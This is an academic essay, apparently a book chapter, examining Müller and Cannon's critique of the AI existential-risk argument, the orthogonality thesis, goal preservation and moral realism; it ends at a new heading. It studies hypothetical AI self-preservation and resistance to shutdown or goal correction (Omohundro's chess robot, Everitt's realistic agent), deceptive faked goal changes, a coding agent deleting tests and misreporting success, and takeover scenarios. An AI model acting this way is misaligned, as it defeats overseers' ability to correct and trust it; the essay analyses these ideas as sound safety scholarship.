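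Legg and Hutter's measure also shows that breadth is different from the ability to question goals. The agent always aims to earn reward, but it may have to win a game in one environment and solve a puzzle in another. To score highly, it must work out what brings reward and how to get it, but it never has to ask whether the reward is worth having. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and picks the action with the greatest expected reward. Müller and Cannon themselves observe that AIXI and similar systems cannot revise their reward functions. Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to compute something that no computer can, but its definition describes an agent with unlimited breadth and no ability to question its goals.

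In an online discussion of the paper, one reader offered a variant of AIXI as a counterexample, and another replied that AIXI cannot reason about its goals at all. Müller, commenting as VCM, agreed and noted that the paper makes the same point. This is a good answer to the question of whether reflection would change an agent's goals. But for the instrumental row of the table, an agent that cannot reflect on its goals is the example a defender needs.

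### Leaving the chessboard

Müller and Cannon's harder question is how an instrumental system could come to consider anything outside its task. Their example is a chess computer imagined by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In the version in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro 2013), a chess robot's utility function rewards only winning as many games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent people from unplugging it. If it believes that a roboticist will keep trying, it has a reason to kill that person, and nothing in its utility function counts against murder. More computing power would help it win, as would money for chess books and tutors, so it may break into computers and rob banks. It would also resist having checkers added to its utility function, because it would then play less chess.

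Omohundro compares the robot to "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess". He explains in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that he chose chess because the goal is easy to understand and seems harmless. Whether most goals would lead to similar behaviour matters for the harm premise. Müller and Cannon argue that the robot becomes dangerous only because it can think about more than chess moves.

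That is true, but Omohundro assumes a robot that understands plugs, roboticists and banks from the start, and whose only final goal is to win at chess. A program that can only output legal moves can't rob a bank, however well it plays, but a robot with arms, an internet connection and an accurate picture of the world can consider a robbery in the same way as it considers a move. How anyone would build such a robot is a fair question about the capability premise, but the robot never has to question the value of chess.

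### The frame problem

Müller and Cannon use "frame" to mean the limits of what a system considers. The term comes from a problem that John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised in the early years of AI. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) describes the problem as dealing efficiently with facts that an action does not change. When a robot moves a cup, the colour of the walls and countless other things stay the same, and a program that checks each of them may never finish.

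The philosopher Daniel Dennett treated this as a wider puzzle about how anyone picks out what matters. In his thought experiment, a robot's spare battery is in a room, on a wagon that also holds a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out without realising that the bomb will come too. Its designers then build another robot that works out the consequences of its actions, but the bomb explodes while it is still going through irrelevant ones.

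Müller and Cannon use a wide sense in which moving between frames means noticing that a different set of considerations has become relevant. They regard this as a mark of general intelligence. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may see that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. They ask why an AI that can widen its frame far enough to consider its power supply would stop before seeing that it should reflect on its goals. Any line between the two seems arbitrary to them.

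But a defender can draw a line that isn't arbitrary, because what is relevant depends on the goal. Bostrom notes in his 2012 paper that, in formal models of decision-making, information that will never affect your decisions has no value to you. The location of the power switch matters to the chess robot because it affects how many games the robot will win. Whether chess is worth playing affects none of its choices, as long as those depend only on the number of wins. So the robot can find every fact that bears on winning without settling whether winning is worthwhile. It might still come across that question, and the other row of the table covers that case.

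The adult in the example may not have changed a final goal either. Winning was probably never the main point of the game, and the adult notices that losing would serve a more important goal better. A reader of the paper remarked online that another parent might think about the same game and decide to play to win, to teach the child that the world is hard. Both parents have considered more than the game itself, and what they do next depends on what they want for the child.

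### The foot soldier and the general

Müller and Cannon also compare a foot soldier with the general of an army. The soldier looks for good ways to follow orders, and his problem, to fight and stay alive, hardly changes. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon argue that if we call both of them problem solvers, we miss the difference between optimising within one frame and choosing among many.

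That difference is real, and it makes the general far more dangerous than the soldier. But the general changes frames to serve a goal that she never has to question. Müller and Cannon describe her as looking for what is instrumental to "winning the battle and the war". She can do this brilliantly without asking whether her country should be fighting, as excellent generals have done in unjust wars. So the example describes just the kind of agent whose danger is in dispute, one that considers a very broad range of means to a fixed end.

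A human general can also resign on grounds of conscience, but this shows only that one person may have both strategic skill and a conscience. To defend their conclusion, Müller and Cannon would have to show that strategic skill requires the ability to question the war. Müller came close to asserting this online, where he wrote that existential risk seems to need a fairly high degree of generality, and that this much generality would rule out orthogonality. He did not explain in that comment why more generality would have that effect.

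In their paper, they also concede that notions of intelligence may lie on a continuum, from the strictly instrumental to one with unlimited consideration of goals, and that engineers might find a "middle way" between the extremes. They do not pursue the idea, but a defender of the argument needs only an AI in the middle, one broad enough to overpower people but not disposed to revise its final goals. In the online discussion, Müller also said that they had left "instrumental intelligence" somewhat under-defined. He added that people who use the notion should give a fuller account of it, based on the machines that developers are actually creating rather than on the theory of rational choice alone.

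### Does all intelligence serve a goal?

Häggström rejects this division. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal, so he treats all intelligence as instrumental. If he is right, there are no remaining abilities R, and general intelligence is the same as instrumental intelligence.

Ethical reasoning is the obvious candidate for R, but an AI that cares only about paperclips could use it to predict how a conscientious official will act, or to write a persuasive essay on justice.

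The philosopher Leonard Dung similarly argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a superintelligence might give better answers than anyone else to questions about what it ought to do, and still not care about doing it. An AI with enough instrumental intelligence could therefore outperform people in "virtually all domains of interest", including ethics, and meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

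Häggström's reply is convincing about abilities, since any mental skill can probably serve some goal, but less convincing about every use of those abilities. Müller and Cannon think that reflection can lead an agent to give up a final goal because the goal is bad, and such reflection would not be serving that goal. Calling it instrumental anyway would assume the point in dispute. But this objection concerns agents that can reflect, so it does not show that an agent without that ability would be harmless.

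*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* starts from a similar idea but reaches the opposite conclusion. It describes evolved intelligence as "inherently value-laden", because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Those needs may explain where an ability came from, but they do not limit what it can be used for. For example, people use their eyes to read, although eyes evolved long before writing.

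### General-purpose agents in 2026

When Müller and Cannon published their paper in 2021, game programs were a natural example of superhuman AI. By December 2026, general-purpose agents built on language models take goals in ordinary words and pursue them over many steps in software, research and office work. Developers had no need to teach a Go program about anything beyond its board, but they trained these agents on text and tasks from many domains. If a missing file keeps an agent from finishing a programming task, the agent may search for the file, write a replacement or ask for help. In doing so, it widens its frame slightly without changing its task.

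*Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) describes a simplified, hypothetical example in which a coding agent is told only to clean up a repository, the files that make up a software project. The agent deletes tests, rewrites the documentation, removes inconvenient files and reports success. Chang uses the example to argue that accepting a goal and questioning it are separable functions, and that developers have to build in the second deliberately.

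Chang also considers an objection similar to Müller and Cannon's. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent agent would take account of long-term effects and other people anyway, because these affect its success at whatever it is doing. One of his replies appeals to the orthogonality thesis, but that thesis is what is in dispute. Another, better reply is that language models have become much more capable within three years but still tend to flatter their users and use tools unsafely, so greater ability has not by itself removed these faults.

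Agents still have trouble with frames in the original sense. *ProRAC* (2025) had language models track the effects of actions step by step and found errors that resemble the classical frame problem. One model recognised that a block on a table had nothing on top of it but missed that the same was true of another block. The best results came from DeepSeek-V3, which newer models have since overtaken. Such mistakes limit what a system can accomplish, so they bear on the capability premise. Fixing them would make a model more competent but no more likely to question its goals.

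These agents are imperfect evidence about final goals. A user's task is not necessarily an agent's final goal, since the agent may carry it out only because it was trained to follow instructions. Many agents can also criticise or refuse a task, so they are not purely instrumental. And none of them can overpower humanity. But they do show that a machine can have broad abilities without choosing its own ends, which was the main point the game programs left in doubt.

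### A single sense for both premises

The definition in the instrumental row supports the argument's defenders. In both premises, "intelligence" can mean the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of environments, including the real world. An AI with enough of this ability could be dangerous whether or not it ever questioned its goals, and the definition doesn't restrict what those goals are. Müller and Cannon's examples show that a dangerous AI must be broad, but not that a broad AI must reconsider its final goals.

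Breadth of ability and goals might still be linked in a different way, through training. Dung observes that developers can train systems to excel at almost any reward function, even one as simple as the score in a video game. He leaves open whether an equally wide variety of rewards could produce systems that can solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only certain kinds of training produced such broad ability, and those kinds also tended to produce decent goals, dangerous goals would be less likely. Whether training works this way is an empirical question, which a definition of intelligence can't settle.

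The four-premise version of the argument does not use the word "intelligence", so it can't be invalid because of equivocation on that word. Müller and Cannon's worry could still make its premise about goals less probable, if AI able to overpower humanity would usually also reflect on its goals and improve them. If reflection cut the chance of dangerous goals by 90%, the product of the four factors would also fall by 90%.

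## Could an AI able to question its goals still keep bad ones?

People sometimes question their own goals and give them up. Müller and Cannon note that we often question our goals when two of them conflict and we must decide which matters more, and that we can also do so on ethical grounds. A person whose parents had raised them to make as many paperclips as possible could come to see this as a poor way to spend a life. A superintelligence greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains, so one would expect it to be able to do the same. If it always did, no AI with general intelligence would keep a goal like making paperclips, and the orthogonality thesis would be false of general intelligence.

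Müller and Cannon take Bostrom's orthogonality thesis to deny "any relation between intelligence and the ability to reflect on goals", but his wording doesn't go that far. The thesis would still be true if every superintelligence reflected on its goals, as long as it could keep more or less any goal afterwards.

### Four ways to keep a bad goal

Müller and Cannon consider four ways in which a superintelligence with general intelligence might go on pursuing a bad goal:

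1. It is unable to reflect on its goals.
2. It is able to reflect on them but would not do so.
3. It would reflect on them but never revise them.
4. It would revise them but still not act on the revised goals.

They answer that people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so all four suggestions go against the facts about humans. But the human example proves only that general intelligence allows a change of goals, not that it requires one or that the change will be for the better. As a reader of the paper remarked online, humans have devoted themselves for long periods to proving Fermat's last theorem, reaching Nirvana and killing whole peoples.

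Häggström agrees that the first way is ruled out, because an AI that could not reflect on its goals would lack an ability that people have and so would not be a superintelligence. He also rules out the fourth, because he takes an AI's goals to be whatever it acts to achieve. On this view, an AI that announced it now cared about ecosystems but kept making paperclips would still have paperclips as its goal. He rules out the fourth way by definition, but the danger doesn't depend on how goals are defined, since the AI's announcement wouldn't protect anyone.

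Müller and Cannon discuss a case similar to the fourth way, in which an AI sees that its goals are wrong but lacks the motivation to act otherwise. They wonder whether an AI without motivation would be an existential risk, but this conflates having no motivation with having no moral motivation. An AI that wanted nothing might well be harmless, but a paperclip maximiser lacks only moral motivation and still has plenty of motivation to make paperclips.

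On the second way, Häggström is unsure. A superintelligence would constantly reflect on its instrumental goals, because choosing good means is a large part of being intelligent. Whether it would also reflect on its final goals is less clear. Humans step back and consider their lives more than other animals do, and "extrapolating wildly" from this suggests that a superintelligence would do so even more, but he thinks the answer may depend on how engineers design it. Timing matters too. One online commenter imagined an AI that destroys all life in order to study Go, proves every possible theorem about the game, and only then notices that Go doesn't matter. (The commenter did not expect this to happen.)

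This leaves the third way, that an AI would reflect on its final goal and keep it. Most of the case for orthogonality under general intelligence depends on this possibility.

### Goal preservation, step by step

Suppose an AI wants as many paperclips as possible, and something leads it to ask whether it should try to preserve ecosystems instead. It has not changed its goal yet, so it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would produce. It predicts that it will make perhaps a billion if it keeps its current goal, and hardly any if it switches, because its future self would be looking after wetlands. It therefore keeps its goal, without giving any weight to the good that switching would do for ecosystems.

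This is the argument for goal preservation, which Omohundro and Bostrom count among the instrumental goals that very different agents would share. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise says that an instrumentally rational paperclip maximiser would, by default, want to stop anyone from tampering with its final goal. Totschnig (2019) opposes the idea that an agent cannot rationally change its final goal, but calls it the predominant view in the literature on the long-term risks of AI.

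The argument assumes that the AI foresees how a change of goal would affect its behaviour, and that it judges the results by its present goal. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out what happens when either assumption fails. Their example is a generally intelligent agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. At each step it gets a reward between 0 and 1, and its initial utility function is that reward. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces the utility function with one that always returns 1.

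The agent adds up its expected utility over all future steps, but gives each step a little less weight than the one before. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the previous one, a utility of 1 at every step adds up to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Suppose that honest chess would bring an average of 0.5 per step, or 5 in total, and that after using the bug the agent would stop trying and win nothing. Everitt and colleagues distinguish three kinds of agent, and with these invented figures they would compare the options as follows:

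| Agent | How it judges the future | Leave the goal alone | Rewrite the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever goal it will have then | 5 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present goal, without foreseeing that it would play differently | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | By its present goal, foreseeing that it would play differently | 5 | 0 |

The hedonistic agent rewrites its goal, the ignorant agent is indifferent and may rewrite its goal by accident, and the realistic agent leaves its goal alone. Everitt and colleagues proved general versions of all three results. They showed that a realistic agent that starts out choosing optimally will change itself only in ways that leave its behaviour equally good by its original utility function. This strengthened the conclusion of *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that a similar agent will not choose to modify its utility function.

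The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and it doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating, such as tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened. A disposition that protects good goals also protects bad ones. As Everitt and colleagues point out, if the designers specify the utility function wrongly and later try to correct it, a realistic agent will resist.

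### The dispute over AIXI

These results bear on the online argument about AIXI. The reader who offered a counterexample had in mind AIXI-tl, a variant that limits its computing time and the length of the programs it considers, but would still need far more computing power than our universe could supply. The reader took Müller and Cannon to claim that a broadly intelligent agent can't keep a narrow goal, because reasoning about the goal would destabilise it. AIXI-tl is broadly intelligent and its goal never changes, so the claim would be false.

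Another reader replied that AIXI cannot reason about goals, and Müller agreed. They were right, because AIXI has no action that replaces its reward function, so its stability is no evidence about machines that could change their goals. A third participant thought the counterexample failed for another reason, because the paper was about what intelligent agents would usually be like, and one exotic exception does not refute such a claim.

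But the counterexample is stronger with a different agent. The agents that Everitt and colleagues describe belong to the same theoretical tradition as AIXI, and they can replace their own utility functions at any step. The realistic ones consider doing so, compare the consequences and decide to keep their current goals.

Müller could answer that this is still not reflection in his sense, because the agent judges goals only by how well they would serve its present goal, not by which is better. But Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, observes that judging one supposedly final value against another seems to require a further standard. If an AI has such a standard and acts on it, the standard functions as a final goal, and the value under review was never final.

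Häggström gave much the same answer to the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors, who asked why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that preserving ecosystems is worthier. Häggström replied that an AI that did so would have had a different goal all along, something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim by some deeper measure. He later admitted that this reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is defending. Müller also conceded online that an agent might need some immovable goal to judge anything at all, and said that he and Cannon had no theory of how such judgements work.

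One might also object that nobody could build the agents in these examples. *General purpose intelligence* responds with a thought experiment in which a being with AIXI's unlimited resources and some goal G tries to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue G there. If it succeeds, an intelligent real-world machine with goal G is possible. Anyone who denies that such a machine is possible has to hold that no designer, however able, and no course of training or evolution could produce a competent machine with that goal. The essay also quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to become before it started feeding the hungry.

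*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* gives a different argument against the claim that a rational agent will tend to keep its goals because keeping them makes it better at achieving them. An agent is irrational about means if it fails to take a step that one of its goals requires. While the agent still has a goal, it can be doing everything the goal requires, and once it has dropped the goal, the goal requires nothing of it. On this view, an agent that abandons a goal is not irrational about means at any point.

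Even if that is correct about rationality, it does little to make a paperclip maximiser safer. The AI would have to choose to rewrite its goal while it still wants paperclips. If it chooses whatever it expects to lead to the most paperclips, including those made years later, it won't rewrite its goal, whether or not doing so would be irrational. The objection has more force against the claim that all rational agents must preserve their goals, whatever their design.

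### When giving up a goal serves it

Goal preservation has exceptions, and Häggström gives a vivid one. A more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, kidnaps a paperclip maximiser and reads its goal in its source code. It then gives the paperclip maximiser an ultimatum. If the paperclip maximiser refuses to adopt ecosystem preservation as its own goal, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If it obeys, the captor will create and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. The paperclip maximiser works out which choice leads to more paperclips and promptly rewrites its goal. (The example works on the two classical theories of rational decision, Häggström adds, but apparently not on functional decision theory, a newer and controversial theory motivated partly by the wish to resist blackmail.)

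Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) collect many such cases in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. They argue that an AI will usually have reason to change its goal only when three conditions hold: it expects the change to better serve its old goal, it cares how other agents treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its goal.

Promises are the simplest case. Suppose Alice's help would bring an AI 100 extra paperclips, and the AI promises her a reward that would leave it with 30 fewer. Once Alice has helped, the AI gains nothing by keeping its promise. She foresees this and refuses, so the AI gets no extra paperclips. If it visibly rewrites its goal so that it considers breaking a promise very bad, Alice can trust it, and it ends up with 70 extra. Stranger changes can help in bargaining. When two agents have to agree on how to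 split $100 or get nothing, one that has changed its goals so that it finds anything under $80 unbearable will probably get $80. If the other agent has made the same change, both get nothing.

The paper by Miller and colleagues opens with a story in which a weak paperclip maximiser realises its programmers will probably switch it off. It could promise to care about them, but they would know its future self would break the promise. So it changes its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and what the programmers want, and later adds human flourishing. By the time it is powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to.

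That would be a good outcome, and it doesn't require the AI to have moral insight. But it depends on people being able to see the AI's real goal while they still have more power than it does. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that pretending to change would serve the AI's old goal better than actually changing. The AI might also hide a program that would later restore the old goal. And an AI that quickly became by far the most powerful agent would have no reason to change its goal for anyone else.

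A series of changes can also leave an AI with a goal that its original goal would have ruled out. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser that form an alliance and make it binding by each adopting a goal that weights the two products equally. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its preferences. By their new goal, the extra thumbtacks that peace would bring outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The former paperclip maximiser now works against paperclips, although each change made sense by the goal it had at the time. It could have guarded against this by making its first change only on the condition that no later change would leave it worse off by its original goal.

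Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version is that in any environment, more or less any goal can go with more or less any level of intelligence. The weak version is that each such combination can occur in some environment. Their examples count only against the strong version, because they show that a clever AI surrounded by rivals may be unable to maintain a pure interest in paperclips. Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible in principle, so he seems to need only the weak version. The examples also offer little reassurance to anyone worried about an AI that has no equals, since an AI's goals are most secure when it has no rivals.

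### Fourteen thoughts about Go

Müller and Cannon have another way of putting their objection. They imagine "AlphaGo+++", a massively improved version of AlphaGo that is superintelligent and wants only to win at Go. According to the usual picture, they say, such a system could have four thoughts:

- It could win by robbing a bank and bribing its human opponent.
- It can't win if somebody turns it off.
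- The more it dominates the world, the better its chances.
- It should kill all humans, because that would improve its chances.

Another ten thoughts would supposedly be out of its reach:

- Winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery.
- It is responsible for its actions.
- Dominating the world would mean suppressing others, which may involve suffering and violations of their rights.
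- Other things being equal, killing all humans has negative utility.
- Other things being equal, it is better to keep a promise than to break it.
- Stabbing a human hurts them, so it should avoid this if all else is equal.
- Some things matter more than its winning at Go.
- Consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones.
- Some goals are better than others.
- Maximal overall utility is better than minimal overall utility.

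Müller explained online that the last thought was meant in Jeremy Bentham's sense, in which a world with a lot of pleasure is better than one with a lot of pain. He and Cannon take the orthogonality thesis to mean that the AI cannot even consider this. It would be odd if a machine able to plan a bank robbery could not think that stabbing hurts.

Häggström replies that "accessible" is ambiguous. A thought is weakly accessible to an AI if the AI can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the AI can also come to accept it. All fourteen thoughts are weakly accessible to a superintelligence, because people can consider them and a superintelligence can consider whatever people can. Strong accessibility doesn't follow, because greater intelligence makes some thoughts harder to accept, such as the thought that the moon is made of green cheese.

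So the AI might reject some of the ten thoughts because they are false. Häggström says their truth depends on what "better" and "negative utility" mean. For an agent that cares only about winning at Go, he takes "negative utility" to mean fewer wins. If killing all humans would not change the number of wins, its utility is exactly zero, so the thought that it has negative utility is false.

The distinction is useful, but that last step is less convincing. People who call promise-keeping "better" do not mean that it wins more games of Go, and a superintelligence would know what they mean. Häggström's second answer avoids this difficulty. If the claim is that killing everyone would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering, the AI could readily accept it and still ask why it should care.

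The fourteen thoughts also use "should" in two ways. When the AI thinks that it should kill all humans, "should" means only that this would help it win, but when it thinks that it should avoid stabbing people, the word is moral. The line between the two lists is therefore less arbitrary than Müller and Cannon suggest. A desire to win is enough for the AI to act on the first four thoughts, but it would have to want something else as well to act on most of the others. Even an AI that only wants to win at Go has good reason to prefer consistent goals, and may keep promises to protect its reputation.

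### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Dung makes the same distinction more generally. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, but not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence that excelled at ethics might be able to change its goals to fit its moral conclusions but have no motive to do so.

The philosopher Peter Railton raises a more empirical objection. He suggests that responding properly to evidence and to ethically relevant features may have a common root, so that a system which fully develops one ability tends to develop the other. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, it might be hard to remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. As Dung notes, this is strictly compatible with orthogonality, because it would make an immoral superintelligence unlikely rather than impossible, but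 the danger would be much less alarming if it were unlikely.

Dung again replies that moral ability is different from moral motivation. This reply works if "responding" to an ethical feature means detecting it. But if it means being motivated by it, Railton's suggestion is also about motivation, and only evidence about how minds acquire their abilities and goals could settle whether it is right. Dung accepts this kind of test. He writes that a critic of orthogonality would have to show that having or learning certain problem-solving abilities requires particular final goals, which Müller and Cannon do not try to do.

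One objection is that humans seem to revise their final goals quite often. Dung has two replies. The first is that our final goals may really be basic biological drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which reasoning does not remove. An online reader of the paper similarly argued that someone raised to make paperclips may have made them only to please their parents, and will stop after leaving home without any change in what they ultimately wanted.

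This reply explains many cases, but it may be too flexible. Hunger strikers refuse food for a cause, and calling that cause a mere means to some hidden drive seems to protect the theory from evidence against it. Dung's second reply is more modest and does not depend on a theory of human nature. AI systems may get their final goals from something separate from their reasoning, such as a reward function that developers choose, while human goals may be more closely tied to human reasoning. Orthogonality could then hold for AI even if it fails for people.

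### Agents without one fixed goal

The argument for goal preservation is strongest for an AI with a single, explicit goal and a clear view of the consequences of its actions. Many systems don't fit this description. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects to treating an intelligent agent as a "unitary optimizer" whose one overriding goal determines everything else it pursues, and argues that the many values implicit in human texts cannot be reduced to a single utility function.

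*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* (Dennis, 2020) gives several reasons why a real machine might change its goal. No machine has a perfect model of the world, so an AI that would never knowingly change its goal could still do so by mistake. For instance, it might retrain itself to make paperclips faster and end up with a slightly different goal. An AI with limited time may also take the first action that seems good enough, and that action could change its goal. In some branches of AI, a goal is a state to bring about rather than a quantity to maximise. A machine whose goal is only to have enough paperclips has little reason to protect that goal once it has them.

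A goal can also shift as an AI comes to understand it better. In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues that a general AI may very well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. Dennis reports that both he and Petersen doubt a superintelligence would be stuck with a rigid definition of "paper clip" and unable to take account of what paperclips are for. She also finds such a machine hard to imagine, but isn't convinced that this proves it impossible. But an AI that came to count anything that holds documents together as a paperclip would have revised its goal without becoming any safer.

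Engineers may even build goal revision in. *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* sketches such a system with the rule

G(t+1) = f(G(t), S(t), Δ(t), E(t))

Here G(t) is the goal at time t, S(t) is the situation as the system perceives it, and Δ(t) measures the gap between the two. E(t) stands for constraints such as ethical rules, company policies and user preferences. The function f turns all of these into the next goal. A system like this can drop a bad goal, but whether it does depends on f and the constraints, which could also be bad. If the system could also rewrite f, we would still have to ask what standard it would use to choose the new one.

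An AI that can change its goals therefore won't necessarily improve them. Müller wrote online that he and Cannon assume the results of reflection would not be random. Another participant replied that this isn't enough, because AIs might systematically converge on seeing humans as enslavers.

Häggström, following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, pictures an AI's goal as a point that moves through the space of possible goals as the AI reflects, and asks where it could stop. If orthogonality holds, it could stop almost anywhere. If every sufficiently intelligent agent were motivated by moral truth, it could stop at only one point. There might also be a moderate number of stopping points, some good for people and some terrible, in which case designers would have to start the AI close enough to a good one.

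### What survives of the charge

If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, the argument no longer equivocates. Müller and Cannon are then claiming that the orthogonality thesis is false, which is an objection to the argument's soundness, not its validity, and they have not shown that the thesis is false. A realistic agent, as Everitt and colleagues describe it, can examine and change its goal but keeps it, however bad it is. The main way left to rule out such agents is to argue that moral truth would motivate any sufficiently intelligent mind, and Häggström concedes that most of his reasoning would fail if that were so.

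Their objection is stronger as a claim about probability. In the earlier illustration, an uncontrolled AI had a 0.4 chance of having dangerous goals. If reflection led 30% of the AIs with dangerous goals to adopt acceptable ones, and 10% of those with acceptable goals to adopt dangerous ones, that chance would fall only to 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.34. To bring it close to zero, reflection would have to correct nearly all the dangerous goals before the AIs acted on them, and make almost none of the acceptable goals dangerous.

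## Would a superintelligence be moved by moral truth?

If there are objective moral truths, a superintelligence should be good at finding them. A paperclip maximiser might then discover that its goal is wrong and give it up. Häggström examined moral realism as a challenge to the standard view of AI goals in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019). He later gave the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" to the set of assumptions that would defeat the argument for existential risk:

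- **Realism:** There are objective moral truths, which do not depend on what anyone thinks.
- **Learnability:** Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
- **Compulsion:** Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them will act on them.

Häggström calls the second part moral cognitivism and the third moral internalism, but philosophers often use both terms for other claims. Internalism in the usual sense, defined earlier, guarantees only *some* motivation, which other desires could outweigh.

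The hope that a superintelligence would be moved by moral truth requires realism, learnability and compulsion. Without realism, there is no moral truth for every AI to discover. An AI might sincerely judge that it has a duty to make paperclips, and that judgment would then motivate it. Without learnability, nobody could discover the moral truths, so they could not affect anyone's goals. Without compulsion, an AI might know what is right but have no motivation to do it.

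So the argument for existential risk assumes only that at least one part of the package is false. A moral realist can accept the argument by rejecting either of the other two parts. The package also covers only "sufficiently intelligent" agents. Dung notes that an AI might overpower humanity by surpassing people in a few strategically important domains, without being a superintelligence. Such an AI could take control without being intelligent enough to be sure of finding the moral truth.

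### What do philosophers think?

Dung reports that in the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 65% of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% towards anti-realism. They were more evenly split between internalism (41%) and externalism (45%), the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right and have no motivation to do it. The survey had no question on whether moral truths can be known, but Dung thinks that scepticism about this has only a minor role in current debates.

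The share of metaethicists who accept both realism and internalism is probably below 27%. Multiplying 0.65 by 0.41 gives about that figure, but this is correct only if realists are as likely as everyone else to be internalists, and Dung thinks it clear that realists are more likely to be externalists. The two percentages alone are compatible with any overlap from roughly 6% to 41%.

The share of philosophers who hold a view is also not the probability that the view is true, and many internalists hold a weaker view than the Tall Order requires. On one popular version, moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal, a condition that an AI might well not meet. On another, they motivate anyone who is practically rational, which would include a superintelligence only if great intelligence brings that kind of rationality. Many internalists also allow that other motives can outweigh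 the moral one, so an AI might be slightly motivated to spare humanity but much more strongly motivated to make paperclips.

### The amoralist

Dung argues that a superintelligence need not be moral even if the strong version of internalism is true, on which a sincere moral judgement always motivates whoever makes it. He starts from the amoralist, a standard figure in the debate who understands morality very well but doesn't care about it. An example would be a professor of ethics who publishes excellent papers and gives others wise advice, but feels no inclination to follow it. Psychopaths may be real examples.

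Strong internalists usually accept that such people exist but deny that they make sincere moral judgements. When the professor says that stealing is wrong, he may mean only that other people call it "wrong", or he may not really understand the word. On this account, internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, and it does not limit what a clever agent can do. Similarly, because vegetarians by definition do not eat meat, we should not call someone who eats steak a vegetarian, but the definition does not stop anyone from eating it.

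If a superintelligence declared killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, strong internalism would imply that its declaration was not a sincere moral judgement, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting".

A critic could answer that an AI unable to make real moral judgements would lack something that ordinary people have, and so would not be a superintelligence. But Dung points out that, on the internalists' own accounts, the amoralist lacks the right motivation, not intelligence. Refusing to call the machine a superintelligence also wouldn't make it less powerful. To make internalism reassuring, its supporters would have to turn it into a claim about how minds work, such as that nobody can fully understand another creature's pain without wanting to relieve it. That claim may be true of many people, but it would need evidence about minds in general, which the meaning of "moral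 judgement" can't provide.

Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, likewise treats moral reasoning, the intention to do what is right, and reflection on one's own moral principles as separate capacities. Lu would credit an AI with an ethics of its own only if it had all three. This is a proposed definition, not a finding about which capacities occur together. An AI that met it could still have an ethics different from ours, so we could not be sure what it would do.

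In *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) found that people infer both moral competence and moral motivation from a machine's intelligence. The inference might be correct, but its intuitive appeal is weak evidence for it.

### Two repairs that the argument doesn't need

Müller and Cannon consider two assumptions about ethics that might rescue the argument. The first is relativism, here the claim that any goal is as good as any other. If this were true, an AI would have nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals, so even a general intelligence could have any goal. They object that defenders of the argument have never stated or justified this assumption. They also object that, under relativism, a defender could call extinction a "risk" only according to his own ethics, and nobody could even discuss whether another ethics was better.

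Häggström calls this "a pretty bad straw man". He is highly sceptical of moral realism, yet he discusses the merits of ethical positions almost daily. He cites the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who rejects the realists' account of morality but is just as certain as they are that stomping on babies is wrong. Häggström is right that people can argue about ethics without agreeing on what makes ethical claims true. Whether humans die out is also a matter of fact, whatever one thinks of the outcome. Nor does the argument require relativism, because moral truths could exist and still fail to motivate some powerful AI.

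The second repair is to assume that an AI could have moral insight without moral motivation. Müller and Cannon ask whether this is possible and note that several traditions in ethics deny it. The amoralist is a reason to think it is possible, at least for the kind of insight that makes an agent good at predicting and discussing moral judgements. Müller and Cannon also say that a defender who adds this premise no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. They are partly right, since the premise would answer the objection that moral knowledge makes every superintelligence good. But the premise leaves open what the AI wants, so the argument would still need a premise about how likely dangerous goals are.

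### Hume, Kant and the "morality explosion"

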